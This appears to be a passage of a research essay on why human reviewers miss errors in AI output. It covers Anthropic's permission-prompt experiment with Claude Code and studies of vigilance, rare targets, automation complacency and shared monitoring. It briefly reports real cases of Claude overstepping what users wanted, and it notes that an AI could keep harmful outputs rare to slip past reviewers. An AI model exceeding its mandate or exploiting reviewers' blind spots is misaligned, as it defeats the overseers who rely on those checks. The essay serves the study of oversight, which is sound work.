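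Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier behind auto mode, an AI system that decides whether each action can go ahead without the user's approval. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

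| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than the classifier alone (89.0%). Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, perhaps because some commands looked less dangerous to both.

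The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed level. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people and do not track the same people as they tire. If the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who approved everything quickly, they might have missed the command early on too. Laboratory experiments are a better guide to why attention falls over a session.

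### What users do with prompts and plans

Anthropic published figures on ordinary use alongside the experiment. Users approve 97% of permission prompts. Many have also arranged to see fewer of them:

- 62% have at some point switched permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer.
- 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.
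- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by June 2026 that approves some shell commands automatically, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

Some of these rules are narrow, but many are broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users have a rule that allows any shell command, and another 43% have one that allows any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether these percentages are of all users or only those with a rule. Either way, between about a quarter and a half of command-line users had let the agent run almost any command.

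The same users say no much more often when Claude Code shows them a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. So they do not click "yes" to everything, and when they have a reason to read, many read closely enough to object.

Several differences could account for this. Users see a plan once, at the start, in ordinary language, but they see dozens of permission prompts in the middle of the work, each for a small step whose purpose may be obscure. Reading a plan is also useful more often, because correcting a bad plan gives the user a better program, while reading a harmless command gains them nothing. This suggests that an organisation might get more real checking by giving reviewers a few decisions that matter to them than by giving them many that don't.

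But the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors, because they can reject a safe plan when they wanted a different design. They rarely have a similar reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder. Showing that people check plans better than commands would require planting errors in plans as well.

The 97% approval rate is also weak evidence by itself. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects every dangerous prompt and nothing else approves 99.9% of prompts, and a user who never reads them approves 100%. Nobody could tell the two apart by their approval rates. Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably safe and routine, but still takes the figure as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

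Skipping the check may even be sensible. Suppose that a user who spends 10 seconds reading each prompt catches 80% of dangerous commands, and that each dangerous command approved loses the user eight hours of work. By the rule for a single reviewer, reading saves time only if more than about one prompt in 2,300 is dangerous. If the agent is safer than that, the user saves time by approving everything, unless the agent deletes something that takes a month to replace.

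### How far to trust the experiment

The testers had no project of their own to protect, so a dangerous command in a practice environment could do them no harm. The single-reviewer model predicts that they would not bother to check. Some may have recognised the command and approved it anyway, reasonably assuming that nothing in a test was worth saving. People working on their own code should do better than 13.6%, though we can't tell from the experiment by how much. On the other hand, these testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which gave them a reason to stay alert that ordinary users don't have.

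Data from real projects suggest the same conclusion but also have limitations. From May to June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they are not the overall rates of harm in each mode.

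Anthropic was also justifying a product change. It published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default for many customers, and the study compared Anthropic's classifier with the manual reviews it would replace. Choosing commands that the classifier handles well would raise its 89%, but would not so easily explain the reviewers' 13.6%, since a "clearly dangerous" command should also be easy for a person to refuse.

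Blocking everything would give a high catch rate, so the classifier's false alarms matter too. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. The sample of 52 is small, and the classifier has changed since, but real overreach may be harder to judge than a planted command. The software developer Simon Willison points out that even 11% of the planted commands would have got through.

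The same post concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for somebody who reviews every action carefully. In August Anthropic still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is sound only if users read the prompts for those changes more carefully than the testers read theirs.

### Failing to look, or looking and missing

The 13.6% is a catch rate, so we can't tell from it how many testers read the prompt. Anthropic would need to get more people to read if only about one in seven did and all of them refused, but it would need to explain the commands better if everybody read the prompt and only one in seven saw the danger. We know only that the check rate was at least 13.6%, less any testers who refused without reading.

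How easy the check was depended on the tester's background. Anthropic calls the group professional testers in the text, but they are developers in a chart caption that Willison quotes. An experienced developer should recognise a command that wipes a disk, but a tester who seldom uses a command line may not.

The fall in detection from 17% to 5% suggests that some reviewers missed the dangerous command because they were not reading carefully, since people do not forget what such a command looks like in an afternoon. If the early and late groups were otherwise alike, about seven in ten of those who would have caught the command early missed it later because they had stopped reading or were reading less carefully. This does not explain why 83% approved it early on.

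The journal referees are less likely to have skipped the paper entirely. Most of them found at least one or two errors, so they must have read some of it. But each error requires its own check, such as comparing a table with the conclusion, and a referee can skip several of these checks even while reading every page and spending two hours on the review.

Response times for the permission prompts would at least identify some testers who had not read the command, since nobody can read a long command in half a second. Anthropic did not publish response times, though a vendor that already logs every approval could record them with almost no extra work.

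## Experiments on attention when errors are rare

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows where every error is, controls how often errors appear and can record where people look. Such experiments show that people who intend to check everything still miss errors they would recognise at once if someone pointed them out, and that they usually miss a larger share when errors are rare.

### Long watches

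During the Second World War, radar operators on long patrols missed signals that were plainly visible on their screens. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem with a clock test, which he described in 1948. People spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial, one step per second, and pressed a key whenever it jumped two steps. This happened 12 times each half-hour, or about once in 150 steps. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each later half-hour.

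Psychologists call this vigilance decline, and they still disagree about its cause. Some attribute it to fatigue. Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued in 2008 that staying alert is hard mental work, and pointed out that people rate these tasks as demanding and stressful. Others attribute it to boredom, arguing that the task is so dull that people's minds drift. Mackworth's results give some support to the boredom explanation. The decline largely disappeared when he told people after each jump whether they had caught it, which made the task more engaging but gave them no rest.

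Tired reviewers need shorter sessions and bored ones need more varied work, so the reason reviewers miss errors matters for how an organisation arranges the work. Either tiredness or boredom could explain why the catch rate fell over a session in Anthropic's test of permission prompts.

### Rare targets

People also miss rare things when each search is short and has no time limit. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to search for tools in cluttered pictures, somewhat like the ones airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% of the pictures did. This tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare is called the prevalence effect. Researchers have since found it in searches of letters, baggage images, mammograms and driving scenes, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false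 feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

When targets are rare, people could miss more of them because they become worse at telling targets from other things, or because they need more evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate these explanations. People's ability to tell targets from other things hardly differed between rare and common targets (a standardised difference of 0.13, which could easily be chance), but their threshold for reporting a target differed a great deal (1.80).

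Suppose a reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each output is. These impressions average 0 for sound outputs and 3 for faulty ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The reviewer reports an error whenever the impression is above some threshold. The table shows how much changing the threshold affects the results for 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are faulty.

| Threshold | Errors missed | False alarms | Total mistakes |
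|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 | 661 | 668 |
| 2.5 | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| 3.03 | 51 | 12 | 63 |

Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2.5 increases the share of missed errors from 7% to 31%, about the same change as in the 2005 experiment, even though the reviewer is just as good at telling faulty outputs from sound ones. A reviewer who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would raise the threshold to 3.03 and miss half of the errors. That is sensible if a missed error and a false alarm do equal harm, but in most oversight a missed error does far more harm, and the reviewer's habits may not reflect that.

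People also give up sooner when targets are rare. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found that prevalence affects both the threshold for reporting a target and how long people search before deciding that there isn't one. Eye-tracking studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* show that people look at fewer objects in each picture as targets become rarer. Somebody who stops early has skipped part of the check, so the check rate can be low even when the review looks complete.

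### Slips and daydreams

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many misses occur because people who have pressed the "no target" key hundreds of times press it again before they can stop themselves. Twenty people each searched 1,400 pictures for a tool, and ten of them could reverse their last answer by pressing another key.

| Share of pictures with a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
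|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity does not affect misses when people can correct themselves, but their data support this only weakly. Each person saw only 20 tools in the rarest condition, and the rise in misses from 4% to 10% could be a real effect that ten people were too few to confirm. Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported in 2009 that people still missed many rare targets of some kinds even when they could correct their answers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reported that forcing people to respond more slowly did not help either.

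Slips like these are unlikely when a reviewer spends minutes on each item, but they seem more plausible when someone is approving dozens of permission prompts. In that case, being able to undo the last answer helps only if the command has not already run.

Recent work has also revived the boredom explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had just been thinking about the task. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the statistical models, target frequency added little explanatory power once mind wandering was included.

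Dewis and colleagues think rarity probably has a direct effect, although this result, taken literally, would mean that it hardly matters except by making people bored. They are cautious partly because their best models fitted the data only slightly better than some alternatives. Relying on people's reports of their own thoughts is also a problem, because someone who suspects they have just missed a target may be more willing to admit to daydreaming.

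### Radiologists in the clinic and the laboratory

The best test with professionals also used planted errors. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists specialising in breast imaging over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory, which took them about three hours, or less than two minutes per case.

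Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. Those seven were clearly visible to specialists who expected to find cancer in half of the cases.

However, the two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were taking part in a study and that a false alarm would not send a healthy woman for further tests. This would make them more willing to report a doubtful spot even if prevalence had no effect. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. They could not test both levels of prevalence in the same setting, because clinicians would have noticed a sudden increase in cancers and nobody could read thousands of normal mammograms in a laboratory.

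An earlier laboratory study by David Gur and colleagues (2003) found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy, and Fleck and Mitroff took this as a sign that the effect might not matter in medicine. But Gur's team used a measure of accuracy that does not depend on where the reader sets the threshold for reporting. Their 2008 reanalysis of the data found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, as they would if the threshold had shifted. The two results are therefore compatible, and the second matters more to patients because the reader has to decide whether to report a cancer.

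Errors in AI output may be much rarer than 1%. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyses millions of searches in a phone game, Airport Scanner, whose players look for illegal items in luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had little practice at recognising the rarest items, so expectation may not explain the whole difference. But a reviewer of AI output also gets little practice at recognising rare errors, and could find common mistakes every day while missing a kind that turns up once a year.

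### When rarity makes little difference

Much of the laboratory evidence comes from experiments in which participants learn after every answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold changed much more in studies with such feedback than in studies without it. The difference was 0.97, more than half the average effect. They also review recent experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells, in which the effect appeared only with feedback. In the blood-cell experiments, this was true of experts as well as novices.

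Without feedback, the effect can reverse. David Levari and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge a series of coloured dots, faces or research proposals. As blue dots, threatening faces or unethical proposals became rarer, people began to apply these labels to milder cases they had previously let pass. A reviewer who responded the same way would raise more false alarms and might catch more borderline errors.

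Reviewers of AI output seldom learn immediately whether they were right to approve something, so the 2005 experiment probably overstates the problem for them. They may still be affected, because people missed more rare targets than common ones in experiments by Fleck and Mitroff and by Dewis and colleagues, neither of which gave feedback. Radiologists reading mammograms in a clinic also don't get an immediate verdict on each case.

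Selective publication may also have inflated the average effect. Smaller studies reported larger changes in threshold, which is a common sign that weak results went unreported, and Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons.

### The gorilla in the lung scan

A reviewer can also miss something because they are looking for something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, people count how often a team passes a ball while somebody in a gorilla suit walks through the game. About half do not report the gorilla, as Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) recount in *Normal blindness*.

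Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small round growths that may be cancerous, and inserted a picture of a gorilla in the last scan. The gorilla was about 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

The radiologists had not failed at an assigned check, because nobody had asked them to look for gorillas. The experiment matters more for how organisations monitor reviewers. People can look directly at a large anomaly without noticing it, so a log showing that a reviewer opened the right file and spent two minutes on the right page does not prove that the reviewer noticed an error there.

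Wolfe and colleagues explain missed gorillas, missed typos and missed search targets by the same limits. People can identify only some of the objects in view during each glance, and searching for small white circles steers their attention away from large dark shapes. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023), in *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, object that this explanation groups together six different failures, which experimenters can tell apart. If they are right, a remedy for one failure may not help with another.

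In one experiment that Wolfe and colleagues describe, people searched for three specific objects, such as a particular shoe, and also for any animal, fruit or game. They missed many more of the general targets than the specific ones. By analogy, a reviewer should do better with a list of specific things to check than with an instruction to look for anything wrong.

Some misses are closer to random. People searching for Ts among Ls miss 5–10% of them even when they are clearly visible, and Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, describe evidence that missing a target once hardly changes the chance of missing it again in the same display. If that held for a reviewer who misses 10% of errors, a second look would reduce the share missed to 1%. A second look will help much less if the reviewer's threshold for reporting an error is too high, because they will probably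 apply the same threshold again.

### Machines that are usually right

People in the search experiments look for targets without help, but a reviewer of AI output is usually supervising a system with a track record. The reviewer may monitor the system less once it has been right many times, an effect called automation complacency.

Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) ran an experiment with a simple flight simulator. People steered and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. People caught about a third of the missed faults when reliability was constant and about four-fifths when it varied. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all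 the missed faults.

People could do the check easily, but they neglected it when they had other work and the machine performed steadily. Given the last result, we can't tell whether they were complacent or reasonably chose to spend their effort elsewhere, as in the model of a single reviewer. An organisation misses the same number of faults either way. Most people who supervise AI systems also have other work to do.

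Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. Some recruiters had a more accurate AI system, some had a less accurate one and some had none. Those with the more accurate system spent less time on each application and followed its recommendations more readily. Their assessments were less accurate than those of recruiters with the less accurate system.

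Those systems were crude compared with current models, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest as a test of AI. The loss of accuracy also depended on the recruiters having something useful to add. If an AI system is much better than its reviewer at the whole task, a reviewer who copies it will do well on average but catch none of its errors.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

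Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. All of them could consult ChatGPT's advice on six written cases, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic accuracy, and the others scored 85%. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the doctors with faulty advice would have done better alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that included this comparison, and wrong AI advice made them much less accurate than they were unaided.

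Other results are less alarming. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart traces in which clinicians accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases and overruled it in the rest. Doctors can also ignore good advice. In a randomized trial that *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* discusses, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own and they could have roughly matched it by copying its answers.

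These trials do not test checks that take little effort very well, because a doctor checking a suggested diagnosis has to work through the case, which is most of the work of making a diagnosis. The planted errors were also common, affecting 12 of 40 suggestions in one experiment and three of six cases in another, so the trials cannot show what happens when a model is wrong once in a thousand cases.

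They also don't show how many doctors tried to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on people who receive faulty AI answers. Nearly all measured whether people relied on the answer, but few measured whether people doubted it or tried to verify it. A doctor who checks a wrong diagnosis and is persuaded by it gets the same score as one who accepts it without checking.

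### Better output and the errors that remain

The prevalence effect and complacency should both lead reviewers to miss a larger share of errors as AI output improves and errors become rarer. The total number of uncaught errors can still fall. At the miss rates from the 2005 experiment, uncaught errors fall from 3.5% of items when half are faulty (7% of 50%) to 0.3% when 1% are faulty (30% of 1%).

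The catch rate falls when errors become rare. Somebody who still relied on a catch rate of 93%, measured when errors were common, would expect uncaught errors in 0.07% of items, but the true figure would be more than four times as high. Planted-error tests that pack many mistakes into a few documents may therefore overstate how well the same reviewers do in ordinary work.

When errors become rarer, reviewers miss more of them in total only if the share they miss rises by a larger factor than the error rate falls. The phone game comes close to this. Players missed about nine times as large a share of the items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time as of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, and the first group was at least six times rarer. Both figures are averages over many items, so they do not show whether the number of missed items would rise or fall as one kind of item became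 rarer.

An AI system, or a person misusing one, could also exploit the effect by keeping harmful outputs rare. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) consider such an attack on people who screen e-mail.

### From pictures to text, code and proofs

Sawyer and Hancock's experiment, which the security company Kaspersky describes in a blog post, is also one of the closest to ordinary reading. Thirty-three students handled e-mails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% carried a malicious attachment, and they were worse at spotting the attachments when these were rarer. The sample was small and none of the students screened e-mail for a living, but the result suggests that the prevalence effect extends beyond pictures. Levari's participants also judged text, in the form of research proposals, but they became stricter when unethical proposals were rarer. An important difference between the tasks is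 that an attachment is either malicious or not, while the line between ethical and unethical research can move.

Some causes of missed targets should carry over to longer documents better than others. A reader's mind can wander during a proof at least as easily as during a search for the letter T, and a reader who expects no mistakes may need more evidence before calling a doubtful step wrong. Eye movements and slips of the hand probably matter less, because a reader usually has to follow the argument to find a mistake in a proof, which may take an hour. Permission prompts are much more like the pictures in these experiments, since they are short, repetitive and nearly always harmless.

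Many easy checks give a clear result, so the reviewer's threshold for calling something an error has little room to shift. When a lawyer looks up a citation, the database either contains the case or doesn't, and a test suite passes or fails however rare bugs are. The rarity of errors can still affect whether a reviewer starts the check and how soon they stop. For example, a lawyer who has found the first 15 cases cited in a brief may not look up the last five.

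## Experiments on time pressure, payoffs and shared responsibility

An organisation cannot easily control how often errors occur, but it decides how long reviewers have, how hard the check is, what they gain or lose by checking, and how many people share the checking. Experimenters have changed these conditions one at a time and measured how often people checked, or how many errors they accepted.

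### Deadlines and extra work

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven reasoning questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Finding the right answer (5 cents) takes a little thought, while testing a proposed answer takes one addition.

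Participants could consult an AI assistant. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to about half the questions and the tempting wrong answer, with a confident explanation, to the rest. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the assistant got 46% of the questions right. Those with it got 71% right when it was accurate and 32% when it was faulty. They consulted it on just over half the questions, and when it gave a wrong answer they followed it 80% of the time.

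The other 20% is roughly a catch rate. As in the trials with doctors, we can't tell how many people tried to check.

In the second experiment, 228 of 485 people had 30 seconds for each question and the rest had as long as they liked. On a question people answered without the assistant, the limit lowered the share who were right from 47% to 33%. But people followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). Perhaps most people without the limit did not use the extra time to check the advice, so the limit prevented few checks.

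Another possible explanation is that some people consulted the assistant and then ran out of time, which Shaw and Nave counted as a wrong answer. That would lower the rates of following both correct and incorrect advice. People did follow correct advice less often under the time limit (67% against 80% without it), so the limit may have made those who answered in time less critical, even though the figures don't show it. However, the difference between the declines for correct and incorrect advice was not statistically significant.

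Time pressure had a clearer effect in the experiments that Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) reported in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to each patient's symptoms. In one experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with or without a timer for each patient. With the timer, people who saw the AI's recommendation before deciding were faster and accepted more wrong recommendations than people who saw it only after giving their own answer. Without the timer, Swaroop and colleagues did not find this difference.

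In another experiment, with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timer on and off every five minutes. Once people had worked with the timer, they behaved much the same without it. If this also happens over weeks, reviewers who learn to hurry in a busy period may keep hurrying when they have time. Swaroop and colleagues also cite work by Cao and colleagues in which time pressure sometimes increased reliance on AI and sometimes reduced it, depending on the task and when the pressure began.

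Extra work can reduce checking even without a deadline. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people watched three automated displays that were right 70%, 85% and 95% of the time. They detected fewer failures when their workload was high. They also overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, perhaps because a false alarm draws attention.

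The same participants detected failures about equally well on all three displays and divided their attention roughly evenly among them. In the earlier flight-simulator experiment, by contrast, people neglected a steadily reliable machine. People may find it easier to keep checking three side-by-side displays in turn than to keep watching one machine that never seems to need checking.

### Making the check easier

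In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer. Earlier experiments had generally found that people accept wrong AI answers as often with an explanation as without one. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking the explanations in those experiments had been about as much work as doing the task.

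In five experiments with 731 people, a simulated AI proposed the exit from a maze. Explanations led people to accept fewer wrong answers in the hard mazes but not in the easy ones, where they could quickly find the way out themselves. In a hard maze, a highlighted path saved them the search, because they only had to see whether it crossed a wall. When the researchers made the explanation harder to check, people relied on wrong answers more.

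The single-reviewer model predicts this, since a check that takes less effort is worth making at a lower error rate. But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because a path that crosses a wall is plainly wrong. An explanation of a legal or medical answer can be fluent, easy to read and as mistaken as the answer.

Later experiments with language models fit this distinction. Blanchard and colleagues report that people rely less on wrong answers when sources are given, while explanations without sources can make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. They suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while explanations only make it feel complete.

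Showing reviewers the evidence may not be enough if it is hard to use. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked five graduate students to verify a chatbot's answers about food and disease. Tables beside each answer listed the facts the chatbot had retrieved, and the researchers had planted errors, for example by reversing which foods help and which harm. The students tended to start from the chatbot's answer, trusted the tables too much, and struggled to follow connections across several rows. With so few participants and no comparison group, the study can only illustrate the problem.

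### Pay and feedback

Vasconcelos and colleagues also varied the bonus for a correct answer, and found that the bonus affected how often people accepted wrong answers. Shaw and Nave tested a related change in their third experiment. Of 450 online participants, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had been right. The others received neither the bonus nor the feedback.

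| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct advice followed | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Right answers without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People became better at telling good advice from bad. They did not simply become suspicious of the assistant, because they also followed its correct advice slightly more often.

Shaw and Nave did not test the bonus and the feedback separately, so we do not know how much each contributed. In the single-reviewer model, the bonus raises the loss from a missed error, while feedback can raise the reviewer's estimate of the error rate. The assistant was wrong about half the time, so a participant who copied its answers had about a 75% chance of getting at least one of the first two questions wrong, and feedback would have shown them the mistake.

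However, people given the bonus and feedback got 50% more right answers on the question they answered without the assistant. Learning that the assistant was unreliable cannot directly explain this improvement, which suggests that people without the bonus and feedback had been holding back effort. This counts against the assumption that people will make checks that take little effort.

Even with the bonus and feedback, people followed 58% of the wrong advice. The bonus may have been too small to make checking worthwhile. If half of the assistant's answers are wrong and a person who thinks carefully corrects 64% of those, the person earns an average of 6.4 cents per check, excluding the lottery, or $3.84 an hour if each check takes a minute.

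Paying people to be accurate may also fail to make them admit uncertainty. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice are less willing to say they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they have a financial incentive to be accurate. This matters where unsure reviewers are supposed to pass the decision to somebody else.

### Having to answer for the result

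Employers can also hold reviewers accountable without paying them for each error they find. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) tested the effect of accountability using a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants could miss an event because the aid did not report it, or follow a wrong instruction although more reliable instruments contradicted it. They made fewer of these mistakes when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

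What reviewers answer for therefore matters, as it did for the airport officers whose managers measured waiting times.

### Heavier penalties and the inspector

The inspection-game equilibrium predicts that when the penalty for breaking a rule rises, inspectors will inspect less and violations will stay the same. Heiko Rauhut's *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009) tested both predictions. Participants could steal money from one another and could pay to inspect others and catch thieves. When the punishment was heavier, they inspected less, as predicted, but they also stole less, contrary to the second prediction.

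This experiment supports the part of the theory that matters most for check rates. People inspected less when they had reason to expect fewer violations, even though inspecting had not become harder. Whether that does harm depends on how far violations fall compared with inspections. If violations fall from 20% to 10% and inspections fall from 60% to 40%, uninspected violations fall from 8% to 6%. If inspections fall to 10% instead, uninspected violations rise to 9%.

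Daniele Nosenzo and colleagues (2014) compared fines and bonuses in *Encouraging Compliance*, using a version of the game in which the inspector gained from fines on people who broke the rule and bore the cost of bonuses to people who followed it. In theory, fines should reduce violations, while bonuses should increase them by making inspection less attractive. Fines did reduce violations, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than predicted. The experiment was not a clean test of whether heavier penalties make inspectors relax, because a larger fine also gave the inspector more reason to inspect.

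### Two people monitoring the same machine

If one reviewer stops 70% of errors, two such reviewers working independently both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% and together stop 91%. If each makes less effort because the other is there and stops only 50%, together they stop 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%, so the second reviewer adds 5 percentage points instead of 21. If each stops only about 45%, the pair does no better than one reviewer alone.

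Psychologists call this reduced effort social loafing. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, measured it with a simulated control room for a chemical plant. Thirty-six people, all but one of them students, did three jobs at once. One was to verify an automatic system's diagnoses by clicking on two readings, which took a few seconds. The researchers told half of them that a partner was monitoring the same system and that only the pair's joint result would count.

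On average, people working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses, and people with a partner fully checked 85. Over the 48 minutes, checking rose slightly among those working alone and fell slightly among those with a partner.

| | Share of diagnoses fully checked |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 78% |
| Each person working with a partner | 59% |
| The pair, counting a check by either | 87% |
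| Two independent people who each check 78% (calculated) | 95% |

The pair's advantage over one person, 87% against 78%, was not statistically significant. The system never failed during the session, so the experiment measured how often people checked but not how often they caught failures. The check rates are unusually direct measurements because the computer logged every click.

Dietlind Cymek, the Berlin psychologist who co-wrote that study, later used automation that did fail. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), people who shared the monitoring made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even when Cymek combined both partners' results, they did no better than one person working alone. If one person working alone catches 70% of failures, a 25% reduction leaves 52.5%, and two independent reviewers at that rate would together still catch 77%.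 The partners may have tended to miss the same failures, or the experiments may have been too small to detect a modest gain.

Other pairs expected Cymek to tell them afterwards how well each member had done. Each member checked and found failures about as well as someone working alone, and the pairs together then did better than individuals. These participants improved before receiving any feedback, so they could not have learned from it how often the system failed. The result is therefore better evidence about motivation than Shaw and Nave's bonus experiment.

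Adding reviewers could make matters worse. Cymek and colleagues recount an argument by the political scientist Scott Sagan that each additional person may make everyone less reliable, until a large crew does worse than one operator. Suppose a lone reviewer catches 70% of errors and each added colleague lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points. Two reviewers then catch 80% between them, three catch 78% and four catch only 68%.

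### Checking after somebody else

Reviewers of AI output often receive work that another person or machine has already checked. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone. Others believed that a robot had inspected the boards first, and saw its red marks around the defects. The marks covered every defect in the first 240 pictures but left out five in the last 80.

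The students who followed the robot found 3.3 of those five defects on average, compared with 4.2 for those working alone. Yet both groups uncovered about 90% of each picture, spent about the same time on it, and said they had tried hard. The two groups seem to have checked equally often, but those following the robot noticed less.

The researchers suggest that people searched less attentively because they had a partner. The prevalence effect could also explain the result. Students working alone had been finding defects throughout the session, whereas those with the robot had seen no unmarked defect in 240 pictures and may have stopped expecting one. The difference is also statistically weak, since the reported test statistic would fall just short of the usual threshold in a two-sided test.

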